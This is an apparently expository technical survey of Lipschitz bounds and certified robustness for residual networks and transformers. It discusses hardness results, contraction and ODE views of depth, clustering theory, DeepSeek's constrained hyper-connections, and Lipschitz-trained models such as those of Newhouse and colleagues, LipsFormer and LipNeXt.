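The product ∏(1 + Lᵢ) is the smallest bound that can be proved from the Lipschitz constants Lᵢ alone. If F(x) = x in all 24 layers, each layer doubles every change, so the total growth is exactly 2²⁴, or about 17 million, which matches the bound. The bound is also 2²⁴ if F(x) = −x in every layer, because this F has the same Lipschitz constant, even though a residual layer with this F sends every input to zero.

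The product also assumes that the change leaving each layer points in exactly the direction that the next layer amplifies most. Suppose one matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next matrix does the opposite. Both have spectral norm 10, so the product of their norms is 100, but applying both matrices leaves every vector unchanged.

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) calculates how much the product of the matrices' maximum amplifications overestimates the maximum amplification of a plain MLP that uses ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If each matrix amplifies one direction far more than the rest, and these directions are random, the product is too large by a factor of at least about π for every ReLU layer. For five matrices with four ReLU layers between them, the overall factor is at least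 about π⁴, or 97.

They also trained small networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer. With only two inputs, a grid search finds nearly the steepest slope:

| Layers | Product of spectral norms | Scaman and Virmaux's tighter bound | Steepest slope found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product is 5 times too large at four layers and about 1,100 times too large at ten. The tighter bound, which treats neighbouring matrices in pairs, removes only part of the excess. For AlexNet, an image network from 2012, the product is 36 million. A faster, approximate version of the pairwise method gives 5.45 million, but it relies on a heuristic search, so the result isn't strictly proved. Scaman and Virmaux do not establish how far either number is above the true constant.

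### Computing the exact constant is NP-hard

Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the Lipschitz constant directly, rather than bounding it by a product over layers, is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. A polynomial-time algorithm that works on every such network would therefore imply P = NP.

The difficulty appears even in a network that only adds up the outputs of k ReLU neurons. At any input, the gradient is the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the length of the longest such sum over all combinations of on and off neurons that inputs can produce. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, all 2ᵏ combinations occur, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 neurons.

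The problem is manageable when the input has few dimensions. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) cites exact algorithms for the longest-sum problem whose running time grows like n^(d−1) for n vectors in d dimensions, so they are practical for two dimensions but not for 768. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm for two-layer networks can avoid a running time whose exponent grows in proportion to the input dimension.

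Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard in general. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) rules out good polynomial-time approximations in the maximum-entry norm and the sum-of-absolute-values norm, under the same assumption. *Parameterized Hardness* gives a stronger result for three-layer networks, where approximation within any fixed factor is NP-hard. This follows from attaching a final ReLU to a two-layer network. If the original output is never positive, the new network is constant and its Lipschitz constant is zero. Any approximation within a fixed factor must return zero in that case, so it would also determine whether the original output can be positive, which is already an NP-hard problem.

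Depth can make a network's Lipschitz constant hard to compute even when the input is a single number. A deep ReLU network with one input can compute a function with exponentially many linear pieces. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant of such networks within a factor of 22/21, unless P = NP.

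All of these results concern the hardest networks of each kind. They don't rule out a fairly tight bound that takes little compute to find for a particular model, especially one trained to have such a bound.

### Derivatives at one input

The chain rule bounds the norm of a model's Jacobian at one input by the product of the layers' Jacobian norms, measured as that input passes through the model. This bound holds only at that input, so it doesn't prove anything about a ball around it. Perturbing the input also changes what each layer receives, and therefore possibly its Jacobian norm, so the error can compound over many layers.

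In a stack of one-dimensional layers of the form x + ReLU(50(x − 0.2)), each layer maps 0 to 0 with derivative 1, so the product of the derivatives at 0 is 1 at any depth. But changing the input from 0 to 0.3 changes the output from 0 to 5.3 after one layer and to 260.3 after two.

A valid local proof needs a bound for each layer that holds for every value the perturbed residual stream could take at that depth. Those values lie in a tube around the input's path, which widens by a factor of 1 + Lᵢ at each layer under the product rule. If every Lᵢ is 1 in a 24-layer model, a change of 0.001 at the start could grow to about 8,400 before the last layer, and the bound there would have to hold over a region too large to count as local.

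*Power law graph attention* (2026) measures how much trained layers shrink the differences between vectors from actual prompts. It leaves a bound over a whole tube to future work.

### Layers as time steps

A differential equation dx/dt = g(t, x) describes a vector x that moves continuously with velocity g. Euler's method, the simplest way to follow it on a computer, repeats short steps of size h:

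xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + h · g(tₖ, xₖ).

This is a residual layer with F = h · g, so depth corresponds to time. ResNets, the image networks that made residual connections popular, were designed to make very deep networks trainable and did not come from this idea (Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry, 2025, *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*). In 2017 Eldad Haber and Lars Ruthotto drew on this link between depth and time and used stability conditions from numerical analysis to design deep networks whose signals neither explode nor die out.

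Let D(t) be the distance between two solutions that start at different points. If g has Lipschitz bound L at every time, D can grow no faster than L · D, and Grönwall's inequality turns this into

D(t) ≤ e^(Lt) · D(0).

For a real network, Grönwall's inequality gives a looser bound than the product, because (1 + hL)ᴺ never exceeds e^(hLN). With L = 1, h = 1 and N = 24 layers, it gives 26 billion instead of 17 million.

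The improvement comes from keeping track of the direction in which g moves the two solutions. Ehrhardt and colleagues differentiate the squared distance between solutions x and y:

d/dt ‖x − y‖² = 2⟨g(x) − g(y), x − y⟩.

Suppose some number ν satisfies ⟨g(x) − g(y), x − y⟩ ≤ ν‖x − y‖² for every pair of points. Then the squared distance grows at a rate of at most 2ν times itself, which gives

D(t) ≤ e^(νt) · D(0).

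The smallest such ν is the one-sided Lipschitz constant, which, unlike L, can be negative. For a smooth g with Jacobian J, it is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part (J + Jᵀ)/2 over all points. Only the symmetric part matters because vᵀJv equals vᵀ((J + Jᵀ)/2)v for every v. The antisymmetric part, (J − Jᵀ)/2, turns a difference without stretching it.

Three velocities with the same ordinary Lipschitz constant show how much this can change:

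| Velocity g(x) | L | ν | Distance after time t |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | Grows by eᵗ |
| x turned by 90° | 1 | 0 | Stays the same |
| −x | 1 | −1 | Shrinks by e⁻ᵗ |

### How large a step can be

A network takes steps of finite size, which can overshoot. For g(x) = −x, an Euler step gives (1 − h)x, which brings points closer together only if h is between 0 and 2. If g rotates x by 90°, each step multiplies distances by √(1 + h²). At h = 1, 24 layers enlarge every change by a factor of 4,096, although the differential equation preserves all distances.

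Katende (2025), in *A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics*, gives a condition that covers both effects. Assume that the symmetric part of J has no eigenvalue above −m, where m > 0 is the damping, and that ‖J‖ is at most M. For any vector v of length one,

‖(I + hJ)v‖² = 1 + 2h · vᵀJv + h²‖Jv‖² ≤ 1 − 2hm + h²M².

The middle term is the damping, and the last term is the overshoot. The layer contracts if the right-hand side is below 1, that is, if h < 2m/M².

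Take m = 1 and M = 2:

| Step h | Squared factor per layer | Total factor over 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 531,441 |

At h = 0.25, the 24 layers shrink every change to about 3% of its original size or less. For the same layers, the product rule only limits growth to a factor of 1.5²⁴, or about 16,800. At h = 0.5, the layers are no longer guaranteed to shrink a change but still can't enlarge it, and above 0.5 they can. A two-dimensional layer whose J has rows (−1, −√3) and (√3, −1) shows that this threshold is exact. The layer combines damping with rotation and multiplies every squared length by exactly 1 − 2h + 4h², which equals 1 at h = 0.5 and exceeds 1 above it.

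Contraction also keeps the tube from widening. If the conditions hold within some distance of the original input's path, and the perturbed path starts within that distance, it stays within that distance at every layer. The proof then needs m and M only inside this tube.

### Transformers fail the damping condition

An ordinary transformer adds the full output of each block, so h = 1 and the condition becomes M² < 2m. Since m cannot exceed M, the Jacobian norm M must be below 2. Worst-case bounds on this norm for a single attention layer are usually far above 2.

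Damping itself is a more basic obstacle. For attention without normalization, let V now be the product of the value and output matrices. If all tokens equal x, every output is Vx whatever the attention scores, so shifting every token by d changes every output by Vd. Damping would require this change to oppose the shift, with dᵀVd ≤ −m‖d‖² for every d, so the symmetric part of V would have to be negative definite.

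A single head of GPT-2 small can't damp a change in every direction. Its value vectors have 64 dimensions and its token vectors have 768, so V maps at least 704 independent directions to zero, and the head can't damp changes in those directions. Twelve heads together could have a full-rank V, but ordinary training doesn't make it negative definite.

Normalization before each block rules out strict contraction, so no proof can assume that every layer contracts the residual stream in every direction. If the same constant is added to every number in a token's vector in GPT-2, layer normalization subtracts it and F doesn't change, but the residual connection carries the constant through all 24 layers at full size. With RMSNorm, doubling every token's vector leaves F unchanged apart from the effect of the stabilizer, so the difference again carries forward at full size. The model's final normalization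 removes these particular changes, so they are harmless.

Some transformers instead normalize after the residual addition. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) derives exact local sensitivities for attention and follows them through both designs, but it does not prove that a complete layer of the second design is a contraction either.

Other work has to assume contraction or enforce it. *Deep Neural Networks as Iterated Function Systems and a Generalization Bound* (Vacher, 2026) describes a transformer block as a choice among simpler maps, with probabilities given by the attention weights. One of its theorems guarantees a single limiting distribution if those maps contract on average. Because the maps include the residual connection and layer normalization, they carry a constant shift forward unchanged, so they can't contract on average over the whole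 space.

In *Stable Transformer-Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, Marino, Modugno and Cognetti (2026) build a transformer with a provable stability condition to control drones and groups of moving agents. They multiply the two residual connections by factors α₁ and α₂ below 1, and raise the stabilizing constant in layer normalization to about 0.1. If the learned scale is 1 and the token's spread has no lower limit, their condition requires α₁α₂ to be below about 0.16, even when attention and the MLP contribute nothing. Their attention term also grows in proportion to sequence length. With 1,024 tokens and heads of width 64, each head adds 64 times the product of its four weight norms. Such a condition is realistic for a small controller with a short history, but much less so for a language model.

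### Does contraction erase the input?

A contraction factor of 0.03 applies to every pair of inputs, including two prompts with opposite meanings. Ehrhardt and colleagues call contraction a restrictive assumption because, if the same contracting velocity acts for long enough, every starting point ends at the same equilibrium and the output no longer depends on the input.

Enlarging the final vectors again doesn't increase the certified radius, because multiplying all the scores by 30 multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz bound by 30. Shrinking improves a guarantee only if it reduces harmful changes more than it reduces the differences the model needs.

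One reply is to ask only that layers never enlarge a distance. Ehrhardt and colleagues use layers of the form

x − h · Aᵀ ReLU(Ax + b),

which take a step downhill on a convex function. If h is at most 2/‖A‖², such a layer has a Lipschitz bound of 1, and so does any stack of them. No damping is necessary, and some differences can pass through at full size. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* builds deep transformers from attention and MLP layers of a similar kind and studies what they can approximate. Its bound of 1 applies when one token's vector changes and the surrounding context stays fixed. Changes to the context have a separate constant, which need not be 1, so the result is less reassuring for prompts in which an attacker controls other tokens.

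Another reply is that a network's layers differ, so they need not share a fixed point. *Power law graph attention* makes this argument, but also notes that if every layer shrinks distances by a factor κ < 1, the set of possible outputs still shrinks like κᴺ after N layers.

Hamiltonian layers, modelled on mechanics without friction, preserve information more directly. With a suitable stepping method, their Jacobian norm is always at least 1, so small changes in at least one direction do not shrink. This prevents complete erasure but does not guarantee robustness, because the norm has no upper bound.

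The most convincing reply is that contraction can be local. For example, the velocity g(x) = x − x³ has a negative slope wherever |x| is above 0.58. Solutions that start at positive values approach 1, and those that start at negative values approach −1. Moving the starting point from 0.9 to 0.95 therefore makes a difference that shrinks to zero, while moving it from −0.1 to 0.1 makes a difference that grows toward 2. Any useful classifier has to separate some nearby inputs in this way. A guarantee therefore requires proof that the given input lies well inside a contracting region, and for standard transformers the proof must first set aside the constant shifts described above.

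### What clustering theory proves

A separate line of mathematics treats the tokens of a prompt as particles that attract one another as depth increases. Normalization usually keeps them on a sphere. The mean-field version lets the number of tokens go to infinity and replaces the list of tokens with a probability distribution. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in earlier work with normalization and non-random weights, the tokens typically gather at a single point.

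Clustering shrinks the distances between tokens in one prompt, which does not imply contraction of the distance between two versions of a prompt. Suppose the query, key and value matrices are all the identity. Rotating every initial token by one degree then rotates every later state by one degree, including the final cluster, so the perturbation keeps its full size even though the tokens merge completely.

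*Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (2024) compares two inputs. It proves a stability bound that grows exponentially with time, and gives an example showing that no slower-growing bound holds in general. In the example, two tokens at opposite points of a circle never move. If both are shifted by a small ε toward the same side, they drift together and merge a quarter turn from where they began. The change grows from ε to π/2, exponentially at first.

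The constants in this kind of theory are very large:

- Without normalization, *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers* (2025) bounds token size by the starting size times e raised to the accumulated norm of V. If ‖V‖ = 1 for 24 units of time, that factor is 26 billion, and bounds on attention grow at least with the square of token size.
- *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (2026) assumes attention scores between −M and M, and one of its stability constants contains e²ᴹ. At M = 100, a realistic value for BERT and GPT-2, this is about 7 × 10⁸⁶.
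- *Quantifying Concentration Phenomena of Mean-Field Transformers in the Low-Temperature Regime* (2026) estimates how far the tokens are from a predicted clustered arrangement. The estimate scales like √(log(β + 1)/β) · e^(Ct) + e^(−ct), where β multiplies the attention scores. If C were 1, the first term would pass 1 at t = 1.5 for β = 100, and at t = 5.6 even for β = 1,000,000.

*Multi-Headed Transformer Architectures as Time-dependent Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (Massucco, Del Grande et al., 2026) comes closer to real models by allowing several heads and weights that vary with depth. Its bound for perturbed inputs depends on the squared norm of QᵀK, averaged over heads and accumulated over depth. Because tokens in the paper have length one, a head whose scores can reach 100 has a QᵀK of norm at least 100, which adds at least 10,000 per unit of time. The paper proposes a scaling by depth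 and number of heads that stops this total from growing with depth.

Most of these models leave out the MLP, treat depth as continuous, or use the same weights in every layer. *Stability of Measure-to-Measure Transformers on Sub-Gaussian Data* (2026) includes MLPs and extends its Lipschitz estimates from layer to layer by induction. However, the induction proves only that a constant exists and doesn't give a value from which to compute a radius.

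Even the clustering depends on the idealizations. Fedorov and colleagues make the value matrices random, as they are before training, and find that two tokens can end at opposite points instead of merging. In simulations by Massucco and colleagues, tokens did not settle when the weights kept oscillating with depth. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026) proves, for its own model of training, that the tokens of a very deep network stay near a clustered state except in a stretch of fixed length at each end. The final layers, which produce the answer, are in one of these stretches, so clustering in the middle doesn't determine how far a perturbation moves the output.

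### The non-expansion property in DeepSeek's models

Some very large models do contain a component that provably never enlarges a change. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed it for hyper-connections, a design that gives each token several parallel residual streams, usually four. If X holds a token's streams, one layer computes

X′ = HX + w · F(rX).

Here r combines the streams into one input for the block F, w distributes the block's output over the streams, and H mixes the streams. When H is unconstrained, repeated mixing can amplify signals. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured a gain of nearly 3,000 across the layers of a model with 27 billion parameters.

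Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, makes H doubly stochastic, which means that its entries are nonnegative and every row and column sums to one. Its spectral norm is then at most 1, by the same interpolation between norms as for softmax. Products of doubly stochastic matrices are also doubly stochastic, so the same bound holds for the product of these matrices across any number of layers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models that use this design, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters.

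The property covers only HX, not the attention or MLP block F or the effects of r and w on the block's input and output. With four streams, the design keeps each entry of r below 1 and each entry of w below 2, so their Euclidean norms are below 2 and 4. If F has Lipschitz bound L and the mixing stays fixed, the whole layer has bound 1 + 8L, compared with 1 + L for an ordinary residual layer. A single residual stream already carries its input forward with a factor of exactly 1. The constraint restores that property for several streams, which helps keep training stable, but it does not reduce the 2²⁴.

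The mixing also changes with the input, because the model computes H, r and w from the current streams. Suppose two streams hold the numbers 10 and 0, and H keeps a share 1 − s of each and swaps the rest. If a tiny change to the input moves s from 0.4 to 0.6, the output moves from (6, 4) to (4, 6), a distance of about 2.8. Both matrices are non-expansive, but the layer has enlarged the change. *cmHC* (2026), which develops the method further, therefore states the non-expansion property for fixed mixing coefficients.

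DeepSeek's implementation also meets the constraint only approximately, because it alternately rescales the columns and rows of H and stops after 20 rounds. Xie and colleagues measured a combined gain of up to about 1.6 across layers, where exact matrices would give 1. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) criticizes this approximation and constrains the spectral norm directly. *cmHC* builds matrices that are exactly doubly stochastic and biases them toward mixing all streams equally.

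Strong mixing brings back a smaller form of the erasure problem by making the streams indistinguishable. In one of the stronger four-stream settings in *cmHC*, mixing alone multiplies the differences between streams by at most 0.6 per layer, which leaves at most about 0.0005% of them after 24 layers. The paper therefore applies a moderate pull, and only in the early layers. Its bound on these differences also adds the Lipschitz constant of the block's own contribution to the per-layer factor. If that constant is 1, the bound for the stronger setting allows the differences to grow by a factor of 1.6²⁴, or about 79,000, and even this figure relies on replacing each block with a linear approximation.

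## Transformers trained to keep a small Lipschitz constant

DeepSeek's constraint covers only the mixing of the residual streams. A stricter approach limits every operation in the model so that the product of the layers' bounds is small. A designer who knows L can then certify an input by running the model once, since the certified radius depends only on L and the margin. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to language models with up to 145 million parameters and enforced the limits throughout training.

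### Keeping the weight matrices small

A matrix stretches vectors by different factors in different perpendicular directions. These factors are its singular values. The largest one is the spectral norm, so capping it caps the Lipschitz constant of the multiplication. There are several ways to do this:

- Spectral normalization divides the whole matrix by its spectral norm. A matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0.5 ends up with 1, 0.33 and 0.17.
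- Capping lowers only the singular values above the limit, so the same matrix ends up with 1, 1 and 0.5. Computing singular values exactly is slow, so Newhouse and colleagues approximate the cap with polynomials such as x − αx³, which act on all the singular values at once.
- Orthogonal matrices have all their singular values equal to 1, so they preserve every length. The matrix exp(θ − θᵀ) is orthogonal for any square matrix θ, so a network can learn θ freely and still use orthogonal weights.

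Brau and colleagues distinguish these methods from adding a penalty to the training loss. A penalty moves the weights toward orthogonality but doesn't guarantee that they become orthogonal.

The choice of optimizer also affects the Lipschitz bound. Muon, a recent optimizer, makes updates whose spectral norm is at most the learning rate η. Weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − λη at each step, so their spectral norm w cannot grow past 1/λ, where w(1 − λη) + η = w. With λ = 0.1, a weight norm that starts below 10 never exceeds 10. AdamW, the more common optimizer, gives no such limit. In 2,400 small training runs, Muon consistently reached a lower loss at a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW.

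A norm cap is reliable only if the norm is measured accurately. Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early underestimates L, and Brau and colleagues warn that the certified radius is then too large. Newhouse and colleagues ran two iterations per step for spectral normalization, and their weight norms ended about 10% above the cap. If both matrices in an MLP exceed the cap by 10%, the MLP's Lipschitz bound is 21% higher than intended.

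### Residual connections, attention and normalization

Small weights are not enough, because an ordinary residual connection can double a change even when its block has a bound of 1. Newhouse and colleagues therefore use an averaged connection from a 2024 design by Tim Large and colleagues:

((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · F(x),

where N is the number of residual connections, 24 in their largest models. If F has bound L, this layer has bound 1 + (L − 1)/N. When L is 1 for every block, the whole stack has a bound of 1 at any depth. When L is 10, the stack has a bound of about 2,100, while ordinary residual connections would give about 10²⁵. In exchange, the direct path gets weaker. After 24 layers it carries only (23/24)²⁴, or 36%, of the original embedding.

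In attention, these transformers divide the query-key products by d, the dimension of the query and key vectors, instead of the usual √d. Dividing by √d suits random vectors, whose products are typically about that large, but a query and a key that line up perfectly can have a product of d. Dividing by d keeps every score between −1 and 1, provided that the RMS of every query and key is at most 1. These transformers also multiply the output of attention by 1/3, because a change to the input affects the output in three ways, through the queries, keys and values.

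Scores this small prevent a head from focusing on one word in a long text. If all scores lie between −1 and 1, no attention weight can be more than e² times another, so in a text of 1,024 tokens no single token can receive more than about 0.7% of the attention.

Finally, they remove layer normalization, which can strongly amplify changes to tokens with little spread. Instead, they cap the RMS of each embedding at 1. They also divide GeLU by 1.1289 in the MLPs, because its steepest slope is about 1.1289.

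### Computing the bound

Attention has a finite Lipschitz bound only for tokens of limited size, and without normalization, nothing resets the size of the tokens. The algorithm therefore needs two passes over the layers.

The first pass bounds the activations. The embeddings have an RMS of at most 1. An MLP can multiply a token's RMS by at most the product of the MLP's two weight norms, divided by 1.1289. Attention can multiply the largest token RMS by at most the product of its value and output weight norms, because averaging the value vectors can't increase their largest RMS. The residual connection averages each block's input and output, so averaging their limits in the same way bounds the result.

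The second pass bounds the effect of a change. In the largest-token-RMS norm, the attention function has the bound

max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)),

where the norms are the largest RMS of any value, query or key vector. The proof splits the movement of the output into two parts. If only the values change, the output changes by at most as much, since the attention weights sum to one. If the weights change, the effect is proportional to the size of the values and of the queries or keys. The algorithm multiplies this by the weight norms to get a bound for the block, applies the residual formula, and continues to the next layer.

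The paper's formula for the MLP mistakenly divides by 1.1289 a second time, although the rescaled GeLU already accounts for that factor. Correcting this over 12 MLPs changes the result by at most a factor of 4.3.

With all weight norms at 1, the activations never exceed an RMS of 1 and every block has a Lipschitz bound of at most 1. With all weight norms at 16, each attention layer and the MLP after it can multiply the activation bound by about 47, so the activation bound reaches about 10²⁰ after 24 layers (12 such pairs). Multiplying the Lipschitz bounds of all the layers gives roughly 10²⁷⁵. Attention's Lipschitz bound contains the square of the activation bound, and these squares account for 221 of the 275 orders of magnitude. Their exponents grow steadily with depth, so the total exponent grows with the square of the depth.

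### What a small bound cost in accuracy

Newhouse and colleagues started from a heavily tuned version of GPT-2's training recipe and measured how often the model's top guess for the next token of internet text was right. Here are the results for models with 145 million parameters:

| Method | Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | None | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
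| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalization | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalization | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The bounds compare the largest token RMS of the input change with that of the output change. The last model matched the baseline, but it trained on four times as many tokens. The model with a bound of 10 had a loss of 5.05, equivalent to an even choice among about 156 tokens, compared with 3.28, or about 27 tokens, for the baseline. Training diverged when Newhouse and colleagues removed both normalization and the weight limits.

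The results were much better on a smaller task. A character-level model of Shakespeare's text, with about 2 million parameters and three blocks, predicted 60% of characters correctly with a bound below 2. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a public baseline that is wider and twice as deep, though Newhouse and colleagues note that this baseline may not be well tuned. They had to relax the cap on the weight norms to around 2 to reach that loss, but the bounds compounded over only three blocks. Their best loss was 1.20, at a bound of about 6.

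### How small the certified radius is

A Lipschitz bound of 10 is a weak guarantee because it limits only the RMS change over the whole vector of logits, and individual logits can change by much more. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a change with an RMS of r has a Euclidean length of about 224r. This can reduce the margin by as much as √2 · 224r, or about 316r, so the certified radius for a margin m and Lipschitz constant L is m/(316 · L). If m and L are both 10, every token's embedding can move by an RMS of up to about 0.0032 without changing the prediction. Two unrelated embeddings with an RMS of 1 are typically about 1.4 apart, so this radius is far too small to cover replacing one word with another.

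At L = 10²⁶⁴, the same margin gives a radius of about 3 × 10⁻²⁶⁶. Even if L limited the Euclidean length of the logit change directly, the radius would be only 7 × 10⁻²⁶⁴. The smallest change a computer can make to a double-precision number just above 1 is 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, about 250 orders of magnitude larger than either radius, so the certificate is true but covers no perturbation that anyone could carry out.

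### A sensitive model or a loose bound?

Such a large bound could mean that the model is extremely sensitive or that the calculation is extremely pessimistic. Newhouse and colleagues suspect the latter, because the model's activations stayed far below their limits. Across a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation entry was 160, while the rough calculation above allows an RMS of about 10²⁰.

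This is good evidence that the activation bounds are loose on ordinary text. But it doesn't cover unusual inputs chosen to make the activations large, and it doesn't measure sensitivity. For example, sin(1,000,000 · x) never exceeds 1, but its slope reaches 1,000,000. Similarly, the baseline's much larger activations don't prove that it is more sensitive.

Better activation bounds alone wouldn't make the certificate useful. Even with a proof that no token in the residual stream ever has an RMS above 160, the rough calculation with weight norms of 16 would give a bound of about 10¹⁰⁷. With a proven limit of 1, it would give about 10⁵⁴. The remaining orders of magnitude come from multiplying worst cases for the weights layer by layer.

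Small image classifiers provide more direct evidence. Newhouse and colleagues trained two MLPs to the same accuracy of 45%, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,619. Under attack, the accuracy of the network with the smaller bound fell more slowly. So enforcing a bound can make a network more robust in practice, at least if the network is shallow. Settling the question for the language model would require either a tighter upper bound or an input where the output does change enormously.

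### LipsFormer

*LipsFormer* (2023) describes an earlier image transformer with a provable Lipschitz bound. As Luo and colleagues explain, it replaces each problematic part. Layer normalization becomes CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the spread. Attention compares the directions of queries and keys instead of using their raw dot product. The residual connections have adjustable weights, and the weight matrices start with a spectral norm of 1.

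LipsFormer was designed for stable training. Two versions reached 82.7% and 83.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, without the usual gradual increase in learning rate at the start. But LipsFormer limits the weights only at the beginning of training, so the Lipschitz bound can grow afterward.

Newhouse and colleagues built a language model similar to LipsFormer, which reached 30.1% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound of about 10¹³⁰. Its attention compares the directions of vectors, which requires dividing by their lengths. As in layer normalization, a small constant ε keeps the division stable. LipsFormer's published code sets ε to zero, which may rule out any finite bound, so Newhouse and colleagues used 10⁻⁶. With that value, the bound for one attention layer includes about 390 million times the norm of the key matrix.

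Even the figure of 10¹³⁰ is probably too low. In *LipsFormer*, N is the number of tokens, but Newhouse and colleagues set it to 128, the width of a head. The bound for an attention layer grows with N², so texts longer than 128 tokens would give a larger figure. The figure also uses the Euclidean norm, so it isn't directly comparable with the other bounds in the table.

### Reaching a billion parameters without attention

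Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid the problem by dropping attention. Their image classifier has a Lipschitz bound of 1 and up to 2 billion parameters. To move information between neighbouring parts of an image, each block shifts some of the channels one step up, down, left or right. A shift with wraparound only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the distance between any two inputs. The shifts are the same for every image, whereas the mixing in attention depends on the image's content.

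Around the shift, each block multiplies by orthogonal matrices and replaces some entries by their absolute values. The product rule gives a much tighter bound for orthogonal matrices because they preserve the length of every vector, so no direction is stretched less than any other. During training, the optimizer updates each matrix along the set of orthogonal matrices. It approximates the matrix exponential in these updates with a few terms of its series and corrects the accumulated error once per epoch.

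On ImageNet, the largest model had these results:

| Radius used for certification | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for each radius. The best earlier result they list at radius 1 is 14.2%. A radius of 1 is small, because a perturbation of that size spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image changes each value by 0.0026, less than one of the 255 brightness steps. But a proof that covers a fifth of ImageNet at this radius is still meaningful. At a fixed depth, certified accuracy rose with width up to the widest model they tested.

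*LipShiFT* (2025) describes a smaller image model that also replaces attention with a shift. The model is called a vision transformer, but its guarantee doesn't cover attention either.

### Has anyone certified a transformer at a useful radius?

Brau and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification.

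The small vision transformers in *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* (Havens, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) come closest to being an exception. They keep ordinary attention but constrain the other parts, and they replace layer normalization with a step that shortens only the vectors above a set length. The paper's bound compares each perturbed input only with the original input, which is all that a certificate needs. The bound is the sum of two parts. The first is the exact maximum distance the output can move when the attention weights are held fixed, and the second is a limit for the change in the weights. The second part is small when the inputs and the perturbation are small.

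CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, allows a comparison:

| Network | Attention | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | No | 0.14 | 73.2% |
| BRONet, a convolutional network | No | 0.14 | 70.6% |
| Havens and colleagues, 3 layers | Yes | 0.02 | 29.1% |
| The same transformer | Yes | 0.05 | 16.0% |
| The same transformer | Yes | 0.10 | 3.0% |

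The transformer is much smaller than the other two networks, so attention may not explain the whole gap. But adding layers made its certificates worse, and with five layers its certified accuracy at radius 0.10 was zero.

In *CertViT*, Gupta and Verma (2023) start from pretrained vision transformers, which can have hundreds of millions of parameters. They switch to distance-based attention, shrink the weights while trying to preserve each layer's outputs, and then fine-tune the model. They report better certified accuracy than earlier Lipschitz-trained networks, but the only transformer results mentioned in their abstract are from tests with standard attacks, not certificates.

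*Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (2023) makes all the linear operations in attention orthogonal. It reports deterministic certificates on several language tasks, and better results than earlier certification methods for transformers. These certificates do come from an enforced Lipschitz constant, but their radii apply to language inputs and can't be compared with radii for images. The assessment by Brau and colleagues still holds for images.

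### Does a small constant have to cost accuracy?

Dividing all the scores of an L-Lipschitz classifier by L makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any of its answers, as Newhouse and colleagues note, citing Louis Béthune and colleagues. Doing this to the model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ would give a 1-Lipschitz language model with the same 39.5% accuracy, at least in exact arithmetic. But its margins would also shrink by a factor of 10²⁶⁴, so its certified radii would not change.

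The certified radius depends on the size of the margin relative to L, the network's Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network classified it with a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 was enough to reduce the margin to zero. A network with a Lipschitz bound of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image. To get a certified radius of ε, training has to reward margins of at least √2 · L · ε.

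Training for large margins can reduce accuracy. The two ImageNet versions of LipNeXt have the same architecture and size, but the one trained for radius 1 is 16 percentage points less accurate than the one trained for radius 0.14. Both are much less accurate than LipsFormer, which reaches 82.7% with far fewer parameters but doesn't enforce a bound during training. Some of this loss may come from the restricted building blocks, and better designs could reduce it.

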